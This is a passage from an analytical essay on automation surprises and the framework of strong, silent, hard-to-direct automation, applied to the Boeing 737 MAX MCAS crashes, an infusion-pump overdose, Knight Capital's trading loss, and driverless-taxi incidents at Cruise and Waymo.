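The A320 studies and accident reports can't show how common automation surprises are. For *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that a pilot has about three surprises a year, which rarely have serious consequences. De Boer and Dekker (2017) report in *Models of Automation Surprise* that the pilots in this survey had a median of 7,500 flying hours, and that 180 of them described their most recent surprise. In 90 percent of these cases, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one case led to aircraft damage.

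These figures support Woods and Sarter's claim that surprises are usually harmless and become dangerous only in combination with something else. The number of surprises a design causes is therefore a poor measure of its risk, since one surprise at 500 feet may matter more than a hundred in level cruise.

De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations of why surprises happen. In Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's model, people trust reliable automation too much and stop checking it properly. In the "sensemaking" model by Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field, people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and are surprised when the mismatch between the two becomes too large to ignore. De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions on which the models differed, and concluded that the data fitted sensemaking on all of them.

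After a surprise, 59 percent of the pilots reported no change in their trust in the system, and only 9 percent reported a reduction above the midpoint of the scale. If the surprises came from too much trust, they should have reduced that trust considerably. This result is the clearest of the three, although it relies on pilots' memory of how much they used to trust the system.

De Boer and Dekker also argued that overly trusting pilots would need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89 percent of the pilots surveyed said they had noticed the surprise themselves. Only 7 percent credited an alerting system. This low figure fits the idea of silent automation, but pilots may prefer to remember noticing things themselves, and they cannot report a surprise that nobody noticed. The question also did not separate pilots who noticed something on a display from those who noticed the aircraft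 behaving oddly, so the survey does not settle whether Woods and Sarter are right that crews mostly discover surprises from the aircraft's behavior.

The evidence on causes is the weakest. Pilots could choose several causes for their latest surprise, and 63 percent of the events involved what they called a "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker argued that certified aircraft systems seldom break, so most of these pilots had probably misunderstood a system that was working. They counted this as support for their preferred model. They may well be right, but their interpretation contradicts what the pilots reported.

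De Boer and Dekker also report that too much trust or complacency accounted for only 12 percent, or 38, of the 315 causes the pilots ticked, which is 21 percent when taken as a share of the 180 events. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems, which should have been much more common, was at 19 percent, apparently also as a share of events. If so, the pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge. When the survey asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge averaged slightly higher, at 3.1 on a six-point scale against 2.9 for too much trust.

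### Whether the labels explain anything

De Boer and Dekker's treatment of the malfunction reports points to a wider objection to this field. Anyone who already knows how a flight ended can usually find something the automation did that the crew could not see or stop. They can then call the automation silent or difficult to direct, so no accident will ever count against the theory. Woods and Sarter's test for a "going sour" accident is open to this objection. An accident meets the test if reviewers look back and wonder why nobody put all the available data together, but people wonder this after accidents of many kinds.

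Dekker has made the same complaint about other researchers' terms. In "Human factors and folk models" (2004), he and Erik Hollnagel criticised "complacency" as an explanation for accidents with automation. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts, and that they cannot be falsified. The reasoning can easily become circular, as when investigators say that a crew missed a problem because they were complacent, and the only evidence of complacency is that they missed it. De Boer and Dekker repeat the criticism and add that using these terms ultimately amounts only to blaming the operator.

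In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three such concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure these through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from task performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's later model shows how researchers could do this for complacency, by comparing how a person divides their attention with an optimal division. By this standard, a pilot who checks an instrument too seldom is complacent even when nothing goes wrong, so researchers don't have to infer complacency from an accident.

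That answers the charge of circularity well, but it requires working out how often a pilot should look at each instrument, which is hard in a cockpit with many displays and changing priorities. De Boer and Dekker also point out that researchers have not established a strong link between checking automation too seldom and reporting high trust in it. Without that link, evidence that a pilot checked too seldom doesn't show that trust was the cause.

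Woods and Sarter's terms have to meet the same standard. "The crew did not notice because the automation was silent" is as circular as the argument about complacency if the only sign of silence is that the crew did not notice. Analysing more accidents won't solve this problem. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, uses the sensemaking model to explain an accident in which culture, mistaken mental models and old equipment all contributed. Such a case can show that the model is useful for organising the facts, but the rival model could be used to organise them too. The claim that the three properties combine is also a claim about interactions, and the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that accident investigators' methods are not designed to diagnose interactions between parts of the safety system.

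Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring the properties before an accident happens. Engineers can state how far and how fast a function can move a control surface. Experimenters can insert a mode change during a simulated flight and count how many pilots notice it, as in the eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots. They can also time how long pilots take to enter a correction. Researchers can then use these measurements to predict which of two designs will leave crews with too little time, and test the prediction with other crews in a simulator. If those crews recovered just as quickly with the design that scored worse, the theory would have failed that test.

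Testing the combination would take a more elaborate experiment, with a version of the same automation for each of the eight rows in the table. If the properties interact as the timing calculation implies, a delay in noticing should do little harm when the automation has low authority and much more when it has high authority. If poor observability did the same harm at every level of authority, there would be no reason to warn about silence in strong automation in particular.

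## The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air dived into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights one angle-of-attack sensor gave a falsely high reading, and a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response.

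These accidents are the main examples in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, and they are a better test of the framework than most. Before any airline flew the aircraft, Boeing had worked out how much authority MCAS would have and how pilots would respond if it misbehaved, so hindsight could not have influenced those estimates.

### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing's early tests showed that these changes would probably affect how the controls felt at a high angle of attack. Certification rules don't allow the controls to get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, because a pilot could then pull the nose too high without noticing.

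Boeing's answer was MCAS, in which a computer moved the horizontal stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack so that the pilot had to pull harder. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT), adds that MCAS was also meant to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

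MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so its largest command, 2.5 degrees, took a little over nine seconds. Once the angle of attack fell, it moved the stabiliser back.

Pilots could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. Using the switches also reset MCAS, which issued a new command if the angle of attack still read high five seconds later. Boeing assumed that pilots would use the switches to fully reverse each movement. If they reversed only part of it, the stabiliser was already too far nose-down when the next command began.

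Dekker and Woods describe this cycle as MCAS switching off after 10 seconds and coming back five seconds later. According to the KNKT, the pilot's own trim input allowed MCAS to act again. That input was also the natural way to correct MCAS. If the crew had left the trim switches alone, MCAS would have issued no new commands, but they would have had to hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

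Two other claims by Dekker and Woods also don't match the investigation. They write that MCAS responded to every pull on the column with double the input in the opposite direction, but the size of its commands depended on the angle of attack and the speed, not on how hard the pilot pulled. They also write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with the switches. With the flaps up, the switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did, but they overrode it, and the Lion Air captain used them successfully for more than five minutes.

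### How its authority grew

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more correction at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit stayed close to the original, at 0.65 degrees. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so two full low-speed commands in a row would move it to its nose-down limit.

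Boeing had used a simulator in 2012 to assess the danger of an unwanted MCAS command, when the limit was still 0.6 degrees. It classed the hazard as "major", the second-lowest of four levels, and kept that rating after raising the limit. Boeing told investigators that the larger low-speed command had been rated only "minor" in its simulator, but the KNKT concluded that the simulator tests had never let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees.

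Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement, respond within three seconds and promptly trim away the extra force on the column. Its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would undo each command in turn.

In the tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that might cause such a movement. The test pilots therefore had no stall warning shaking the column and no disagreeing instruments to sort out. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle predicts that this kind of test will underestimate how long a crew needs to respond.

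Because the hazard was rated "major," Boeing did not have to trace which single faults could trigger it or use a second sensor. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating sides.

The permitted failure rate was one per 100,000 flight hours for a "major" hazard and one per 10 million for a "hazardous" one, the next level up. The KNKT estimated that a vane had failed about once per million hours on the MAX, which would meet the first limit but exceed the second. It based that estimate on a single failure in a small fleet. Across all 737s, Boeing had counted 25 false or unexplained stall warnings soon after take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly due to these sensors. That is about one per 10 million hours, which is close to the stricter limit. Boeing knew such failures happened, and this is a stronger argument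 for a second sensor than either rate.

### The flight before the accident

On 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, an engineer in Bali replaced the left vane on the Lion Air aircraft because of earlier instrument faults. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The KNKT thought Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had most likely miscalibrated it. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reported that Xtra disagreed with the US regulator's findings about its work. A test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer did not record the readings, and the photographs he later supplied as proof showed a different aircraft.

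That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the fault that would bring it down the next morning. The stall warning began at take-off. The captain compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong, and handed control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned them that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back.

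The captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and treated it as a runaway, an older and better-known fault in which the trim motor does not stop. He cut power to the motor with the two cutout switches. When he later restored power, the nose-down trimming returned almost at once, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand with a wheel beside the thrust levers until they landed.

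The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to find this solution. Afterwards, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but did not mention the stall warning or the cutout switches. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore worked on the wrong parts.

### Lion Air Flight 610

The next crew took off at 6:20 a.m. local time. The stall warning on the captain's side started as the nose wheel left the runway, and messages showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The captain flew by hand while the first officer looked for the right checklist.

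At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but the stabiliser kept moving. On the cockpit's trim scale, where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down, it went from 6.1 to 3.8. He called for the flaps to come out again and trimmed the nose up. The aircraft lost about 600 feet.

MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, although another automatic function still made slower or briefer nose-down inputs. The pilots kept the flaps out for more than two minutes without knowing that this prevented MCAS from operating. They then retracted them, with no discussion on the cockpit recording. MCAS started again at 6:25:27, the same second the flaps were fully retracted.

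The KNKT's log lists 21 activations over the next five minutes. The captain used the electric trim after each one and kept the aircraft close to 5,000 feet. The first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering a controller, who gave them eight heading changes. The captain never told the first officer how often he had to trim. At 6:30:48 the captain asked him to take over.

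| Local time | MCAS pushes the nose down for | Trim scale afterwards | Pull on the column | First officer then trims up for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | – | 1 second |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 pounds | 5 seconds in two inputs |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds | 2 seconds |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds | 2 seconds |

The scale had read 5.4 before the first of these commands. In the next 48 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10, while pulling harder and harder on the column. Certification rules allow a pull of at most 75 pounds, with both hands and for a short time. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was below 4,000 feet and falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS activated once more, and the recording stopped at 6:31:54.

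### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin in which it instructed crews to respond to unwanted nose-down trim with the runaway stabiliser procedure, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew used that procedure.

Shortly after take-off, the aircraft's left vane read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3, according to the KNKT's account of Ethiopia's preliminary report. The stall warning came on and stayed on until near the end of the flight. The crew engaged the autopilot, which kept MCAS inactive until the autopilot disengaged. MCAS then issued four nose-down commands. The pilots countered with electric trim, moved the cutout switches, and found that trimming by hand did not work.

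Dekker and Woods explain that the aircraft was by then flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the stabiliser. They turned the electric trim back on, which also brought back MCAS, and lost control. The recorded data fits this sequence, since only three of the four commands moved the stabiliser, and a command would have no effect while the motor had no power.

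### What the crews could see

The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016, the same month it increased MCAS's authority, Boeing proposed leaving the function out of the flight manual and the training on differences from older 737s. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted this. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background without crew input, that crews were unlikely ever to encounter it, and that existing procedures covered its failure. FAA rules also require manufacturers to exclude anything not under the crew's control from the manual's procedures.

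By that reasoning, a function that operates without the crew's input need not be mentioned. Woods and Sarter would conclude the opposite, since people most need information about actions they did not ask for.

The MAX was also supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. A software error linked this message to an optional angle-of-attack display that only about 20 percent of airlines had bought, and Lion Air was not among them. Dekker and Woods write that the message was missing from 80 percent of the worldwide fleet, which may be about right, but the 20 percent figure counts airlines, not aircraft. They also write that Boeing knew of the error in 2015, while the KNKT dates this to 2017, a few months after deliveries began. Boeing decided that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to restore it in 2020.

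A working message would have helped the pilots less than its prominence in the dispute suggests, because it did not mention the stabiliser and its checklist contained no actions for the crew. It might have been more useful to the mechanics in Jakarta the night before, because its maintenance procedure required them to check the vanes' readings. The procedures they followed instead could not have revealed the fault.

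The pilots had one direct sign of what MCAS was doing. The trim wheels beside their knees turn whenever the stabiliser moves, and Boeing's hazard assessment relied on crews noticing this. But the wheels also turn during normal flight, and the KNKT thought that the rattle of the stall warning could have drowned out their sound. The movement also stopped and started, whereas an ordinary stabiliser runaway is continuous. As on Flight 1951, the data was available, but the pilots had to pick it out from several more noticeable signals and know what it meant.

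### What the crews could do about it

On every Boeing aircraft before the MAX, a pilot could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling the column against it, according to an international review by regulators quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an analysis on an aviation blog. MCAS could not work with this safeguard in place, because its purpose was to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up. Boeing therefore disabled the safeguard whenever MCAS was active. The Lion Air captain's first reaction, within two seconds, would have stopped the stabiliser on an older 737.

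The remaining controls each had a drawback. The electric trim switches worked well only if pilots held them long enough to undo each MCAS command completely, and pilots got no prompt to do so. The cutout switches stopped MCAS permanently, but they also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The manual trim wheel still worked after that, unless the aircraft was too far out of trim or flying too fast.

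The order in which pilots used these controls therefore mattered. A crew that trimmed the aircraft back to neutral before cutting power to the trim motor could fly on safely by hand, as the crew of the previous flight did. If they cut the power while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, it stayed that way and they lost electric trim, the strongest tool for correcting it. At Nagoya, too, switching off the automation left the stabiliser where the automation had put it.

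The automation's silence was the larger problem on the Lion Air flight, where the crew never worked out what was moving the nose. The Ethiopian crew identified the fault and used the published remedy, and their main difficulty was directing the automation. In both accidents, the authority of MCAS determined how quickly a delay or a partial correction became fatal.

### What Boeing changed

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and not act if they disagree, as described in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*. This makes the automation less likely to be wrong, but doesn't change how strong, silent or difficult to direct it is when it is wrong.

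Other changes reduced MCAS's authority. It now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and a pilot can always overcome its command by pulling on the column. If both angle-of-attack vanes gave the same false reading, MCAS would push the nose down once, by a limited amount.

Boeing improved observability by making the disagreement message work on every aircraft and describing MCAS in the manuals. Pilots now also need simulator training and have a revised runaway procedure, which help them redirect the trim through knowledge and practice. But the cutout switches and hand-turned wheel remain, so reducing MCAS's authority does the most to prevent a repeat of the Ethiopian crew's situation.

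*Is Boeing 737-MAX Still Safe?* (2023) argues that the revised MCAS solves the original problems but may create new ones. According to the paper, a design that always gives one side final authority will fail whenever that side is mistaken, and a pilot can be mistaken too. It proposes a version of MCAS that chooses between the pilot's and the computer's input according to the situation. The point about pilots is fair, and it is why the F-16 has automatic ground collision avoidance. But the proposed system would need its own model of the situation, which could also be wrong, and the crew would have to keep track of its choices. The paper's analysis is also preliminary, whereas the danger of an MCAS that pilots could not overpower is documented.

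### The dispute over causes

Engineers often attribute the accidents to MCAS's reliance on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The KNKT wrote that MCAS "was not a fail-safe design and did not include redundancy". The case for this is very strong, since one faulty part started each accident. Comparing the two angle-of-attack vanes would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight.

This explanation is weak because it suggests that a second sensor would have made the rest of the design acceptable. On Qantas Flight 72, the automation acted on a false value despite three air data units, and everyone survived largely because the affected functions had tight limits. Redundancy makes automation less likely to act on false data, but the framework concerns what happens after it does.

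*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) describes four possible flaws in how Boeing developed the software. Bergstra and Burgess worked as outsiders from public claims, so these flaws are only candidates. The investigation does not suggest that the code departed from its specification. The code acted correctly for an aircraft whose nose was too high, which is what Norbert Wiener meant by a literal-minded machine.

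A second explanation emphasises the crews. The KNKT found that Lion Air's first officer had not memorised the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed and took minutes to find the checklist. His training records showed repeated difficulty handling the aircraft. The captain did not brief him before handing over control, and neither pilot declared an emergency, which might have spared them the controller's instructions. Another crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault the night before.

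The US National Transportation Safety Board made a similar argument about the second accident. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, it agreed that the unwanted MCAS commands were part of the cause. But it objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew, who could have recovered by using more electric trim and managing thrust. Thrust mattered because the trim wheel became harder to turn as the aircraft flew faster.

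These criticisms are well founded. The framework adds a comparison between what the crews did and what Boeing had relied on them to do. Both Lion Air crews pulled on the column within about three seconds, as Boeing had assumed. But Boeing also assumed they would then trim away the force, and neither crew did so consistently. Even the crew who survived needed 220 seconds to understand the fault. In terms of the timing condition, the crews noticed a problem almost immediately, but understanding it took far longer than the design allowed.

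The successful flight also had advantages that a designer could not count on. Its captain had discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer, and a third pilot could watch the aircraft while the other two worked. The flight shows that recovery was possible, but one success and one failure with the same aircraft are weak evidence that an average crew would recover. Better training would have improved the odds, but nobody could train pilots to handle a function that the manuals did not mention.

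The remaining explanation concerns Boeing and its regulator, the FAA. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists among the report's main themes the pressure to cut costs and keep to the production schedule while competing with the Airbus A320neo. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it is a less neutral source than an accident investigation, but it drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

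The KNKT's findings support part of this account. Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the larger MCAS limit and included it in one system description, but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA specialists who reviewed flight controls may therefore not have known that MCAS's authority had roughly quadrupled. The increase was also hard for the pilots to see.

Commercial pressure, unlike the framework, can explain why a company with long experience of cockpit automation built a function like this. Boeing wanted pilots to move to the MAX without simulator training, which would have been harder to justify if a new flight-control function had to be explained to them. The framework explains why these decisions were so dangerous together. Leaving a weak function out of the manual might have done little harm, and pilots would have had a much better chance with a strong one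 if they had known about it and could have stopped it by pulling on the column.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since an aircraft that met them had crashed twice in less than five months. For example, when Boeing rated the hazard, the rules of the time allowed it to assume that the crew would respond correctly to a failure and did not require it to include human error in its risk calculation.

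## Infusion pumps, stock trading and driverless cars

Woods and Sarter drew on studies of hospital equipment as well as cockpits for their framework. Dekker and Woods later listed stock trading and the control of vehicles' paths among the areas where literal-minded automation already causes trouble. These mentions are too brief to show how well the three properties fit each field.

### A drug infusion during heart surgery

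An infusion controller regulates how fast a drug flows from a hanging bag into a patient's vein. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe an incident with controllers that regulated the flow by detecting drops as they fell through a small chamber connected to the bag. The staff had set up five of these controllers before a coronary bypass operation. Their tubes met at a row of stopcocks (small valves) and continued to the patient as one line.

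When the surgeons opened the breastbone, the patient's systolic blood pressure was above 160. To lower it, a physician started an infusion of sodium nitroprusside at ten drops a minute. Nobody knew that the controller's assembly would let the drug flow freely.

| What the staff did | What the controller indicated | What the drug was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Started the controller | An alarm for no flow | Nothing, because a stopcock further down the line was closed |
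| Opened the stopcock and restarted | The same alarm | Pouring into the patient |
| Pressed "off" as the pressure fell | That it was off | Still pouring |

The second alarm was false. The drug was running so fast that it formed a continuous stream instead of separate drops. The controller's sensor detected no drops, and its software treated that as no flow, which would have been correct if a valve had been closed.

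Systolic pressure dropped below 60. The staff looked for the cause and ruled out the nitroprusside controller because it was off. The sensor covered the drip chamber and an aluminium shield surrounded the emptying bag, so both were hard to see. With five devices side by side, it was also hard to trace which tube went where. The staff looked at the bags only when they were hanging a new one, with a drug to raise the pressure, and by then the nitroprusside was almost gone.

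The patient suffered no lasting harm, because the staff treated the low blood pressure without knowing its cause. They gave repeated doses of two drugs that raise blood pressure and quickly moved the patient onto the heart-lung machine. Cook and Woods call this disturbance management, and note that the choice of drug was ideal for countering an overdose the staff did not know about. Flight crews can sometimes do the same by flying the aircraft first and finding the fault later. This approach works only if the person can directly oppose the effect, and the captain at Nagoya had largely lost that ability by the time he took over.

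The device sounded two alarms, but it still counts as "silent" under the definition of observability because the alarms made it harder to work out what the drug was doing. A controller with no alarm might have hindered the diagnosis less, since the staff would have had one less reason to rule out the true cause.

Directability was low in an unusual way, because the "off" button in the operating room cut the power but left the path for the drug open. At Nagoya, the off switch at least stopped the autopilots. The staff could have stopped the flow at once by closing the stopcock by hand, but they had no reason to do so.

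Authority is the hardest of the three to rate. The controller normally had a good deal of it, because it released a potent drug without anyone approving each change in flow. But in this incident the device caused harm by failing to hold the drug back, and nobody had to fight it as the pilots fought MCAS. The incident is therefore a clear example of low observability and a misleading off switch, but a weaker example of strong automation. Cook and Woods used the incident to explain how attention works under pressure, and they wrote before the phrase "strong, silent and difficult-to-direct" existed, so these ratings are an interpretation of their account.

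### How hospital staff adapt

The physicians in the nitroprusside case were comparatively experienced with the controllers, so inexperience does not explain their mistake. Cook and Woods cite several studies, including a 1993 study of the device by Moll van Charante and colleagues, in which practitioners could be unaware of gaps in their understanding of equipment. People who stick to a few familiar methods may never run into those gaps, and so have no reason to correct them.

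Obradovich and Woods (1996), in *Users as designers*, examined the deficiencies in another infusion device's interface and how its users coped with them. The device had been adapted to give the drug terbutaline to women at risk of early labour. The title refers to the nurses, who finished the design themselves by adapting the device to their work.

*Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) describes how physicians learned to use a new computerised system for monitoring patients, not delivering drugs, during 22 heart and chest operations. The system created extra mental and physical work, which tended to come at the busiest moments. Earl Wiener called this clumsy automation. The physicians responded by changing both the system's setup and how they did their own tasks.

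These studies support part of Woods and Sarter's claim that aviation and medicine have the same patterns. Hospital equipment can be hard to understand and most demanding when staff are busiest. But a monitor that only displays a patient's condition has almost no authority over the patient, so the 1996 monitoring study provides little evidence about strong automation.

Skilled users also hide poor design by adapting to it, as they do in airlines. When US hospitals report harm involving a pump, manufacturers have typically replied that the device performed as designed and that a person made the error. Cockpit designers told Woods and Sarter much the same. Reports that cluster around particular functions of a pump are evidence against this reply, because mistakes caused by carelessness would be spread across the whole interface.

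### Newer pumps and automatic dosing

"Smart" pumps now carry a library of drugs with preset dose limits. The pump sounds and displays an alarm when a nurse enters a dose outside these limits, and the nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. The limits guard against typing errors but not every cause of overdose. *Tubing Misload Allows Free Flow Event* describes a smart pump whose tubing was in the wrong position, so the drug flowed past the pump's mechanism and the dose limits could not stop it.

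Better controls may reduce the errors that come from handling many pumps at once. In a simulated intensive care unit, 18 nurses worked either with separate controls on each pump or with one bedside screen for all of them. Those with the single screen needed about 40 clicks instead of 73 and made an average of one error instead of three, but they were no faster. The study was small, but it tested the design without putting patients at risk. *Infusion pump comparison during perioperative cardiac surgery simulation* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) also used simulation, comparing two commercial pumps on usability, medication errors and programming workload among experienced staff and trainees.

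Closed-loop systems go further by measuring something in the patient, such as blood pressure, and adjusting the dose themselves. There is a good case for letting them do this. When staff set the dose of drugs that raise blood pressure, patients have spent around half of their treatment time outside a reasonable target range, because nobody can watch one patient and adjust a pump every few seconds. Automatic controllers have outperformed manual control at this task in the operating room.

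The danger is a false measurement, as it was with the 737 MAX. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read too low. Some automatic insulin pumps rely on such sensors, and a pump that responds correctly to a falsely low reading will withhold insulin from a person who needs it. Abbott reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault. These figures include people who decide their own doses, so they do not measure how dangerous automatic pumps are.

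### Knight Capital

For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a large US stockbroking firm, bought and sold shares that nobody wanted, losing the firm more than $460 million. Dekker and Woods cite the case as an example of the financial losses that misbehaving automation can cause. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) detailed the case in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

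Knight's order router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders that it sent to exchanges. Until 2003 the router used a function called Power Peg, which kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left the code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when a parent order was complete.

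In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

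When the market opened, orders with the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending out child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning.

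The router had very high authority because it could commit the firm's money without approval and was not subject to any automatic limit. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the people who received them generally did not read them. Woods and Sarter found the same gap between available data and observability in mode labels, but Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 to correct the fault without losing any money.

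After the market opened, senior staff quickly saw unwanted positions building up. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it did not show the limits for each account, so viewers had to know them. By then, the main difficulty was that the staff did not know which part of the software was responsible, and the software kept trading while they tried to find out.

In one attempt to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Going back to the previous version is a standard response to a faulty software release, and often the right one. But here the previous version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag that switched it on, so all eight servers now ran the defective function. The staff could easily change what the automation did, but they made the problem worse because they misunderstood what it was doing.

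Directability was also low because Knight had no written procedures for such an incident, so nobody had decided in advance who should shut off the router or when. Stopping it earlier would have limited the loss but not cancelled the trades already made.

Poor software management explains how the fault at Knight began. The firm kept dead code, reused an old flag and did not check the installation, and avoiding any one of these mistakes might have prevented the fault. Poor management of the software is a weaker explanation for why one missed server cost $460 million. A working limit on the account would have stopped the orders early even if every mistake in the code had remained. The SEC's case rested largely on the missing controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

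### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath. She was seriously injured.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to that analysis, the taxi's software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The taxi was designed to pull out of traffic after a minor collision of that kind, which is sensible when the collision is with another car. The taxi stopped for the second time only because a wheel began to turn abnormally and the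 software treated this as a mechanical fault.

A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known some kind of impact had occurred and would have checked before driving on.

The taxi had full authority over its steering, brakes and motor, and nobody was aboard to oppose it. Observability was low for Cruise's remote staff, who would have had to realise from video that a person was under the car. If the taxi sped up steadily from rest to 7.7 miles an hour, it covered the 20 feet in about three and a half seconds. Nobody can receive a video, understand it and send a command in that time, so directability was effectively nil and the observability rating is almost irrelevant.

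Cruise corrected the problem by limiting what the car could do. In November 2023 it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after such a collision. A better display would not have helped, for the same reason that it would not have helped on Qantas Flight 72.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that October, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. That was a failure by people who already had the video, so it is a different problem from automation that is hard to observe. Dekker and Woods do not discuss this collision, so applying the three properties to it goes beyond their claims.

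### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had almost the opposite problem. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and to traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymo taxis stopped in the road, some at junctions, and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

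Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025). But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm what it should do. With so many lights out, these requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

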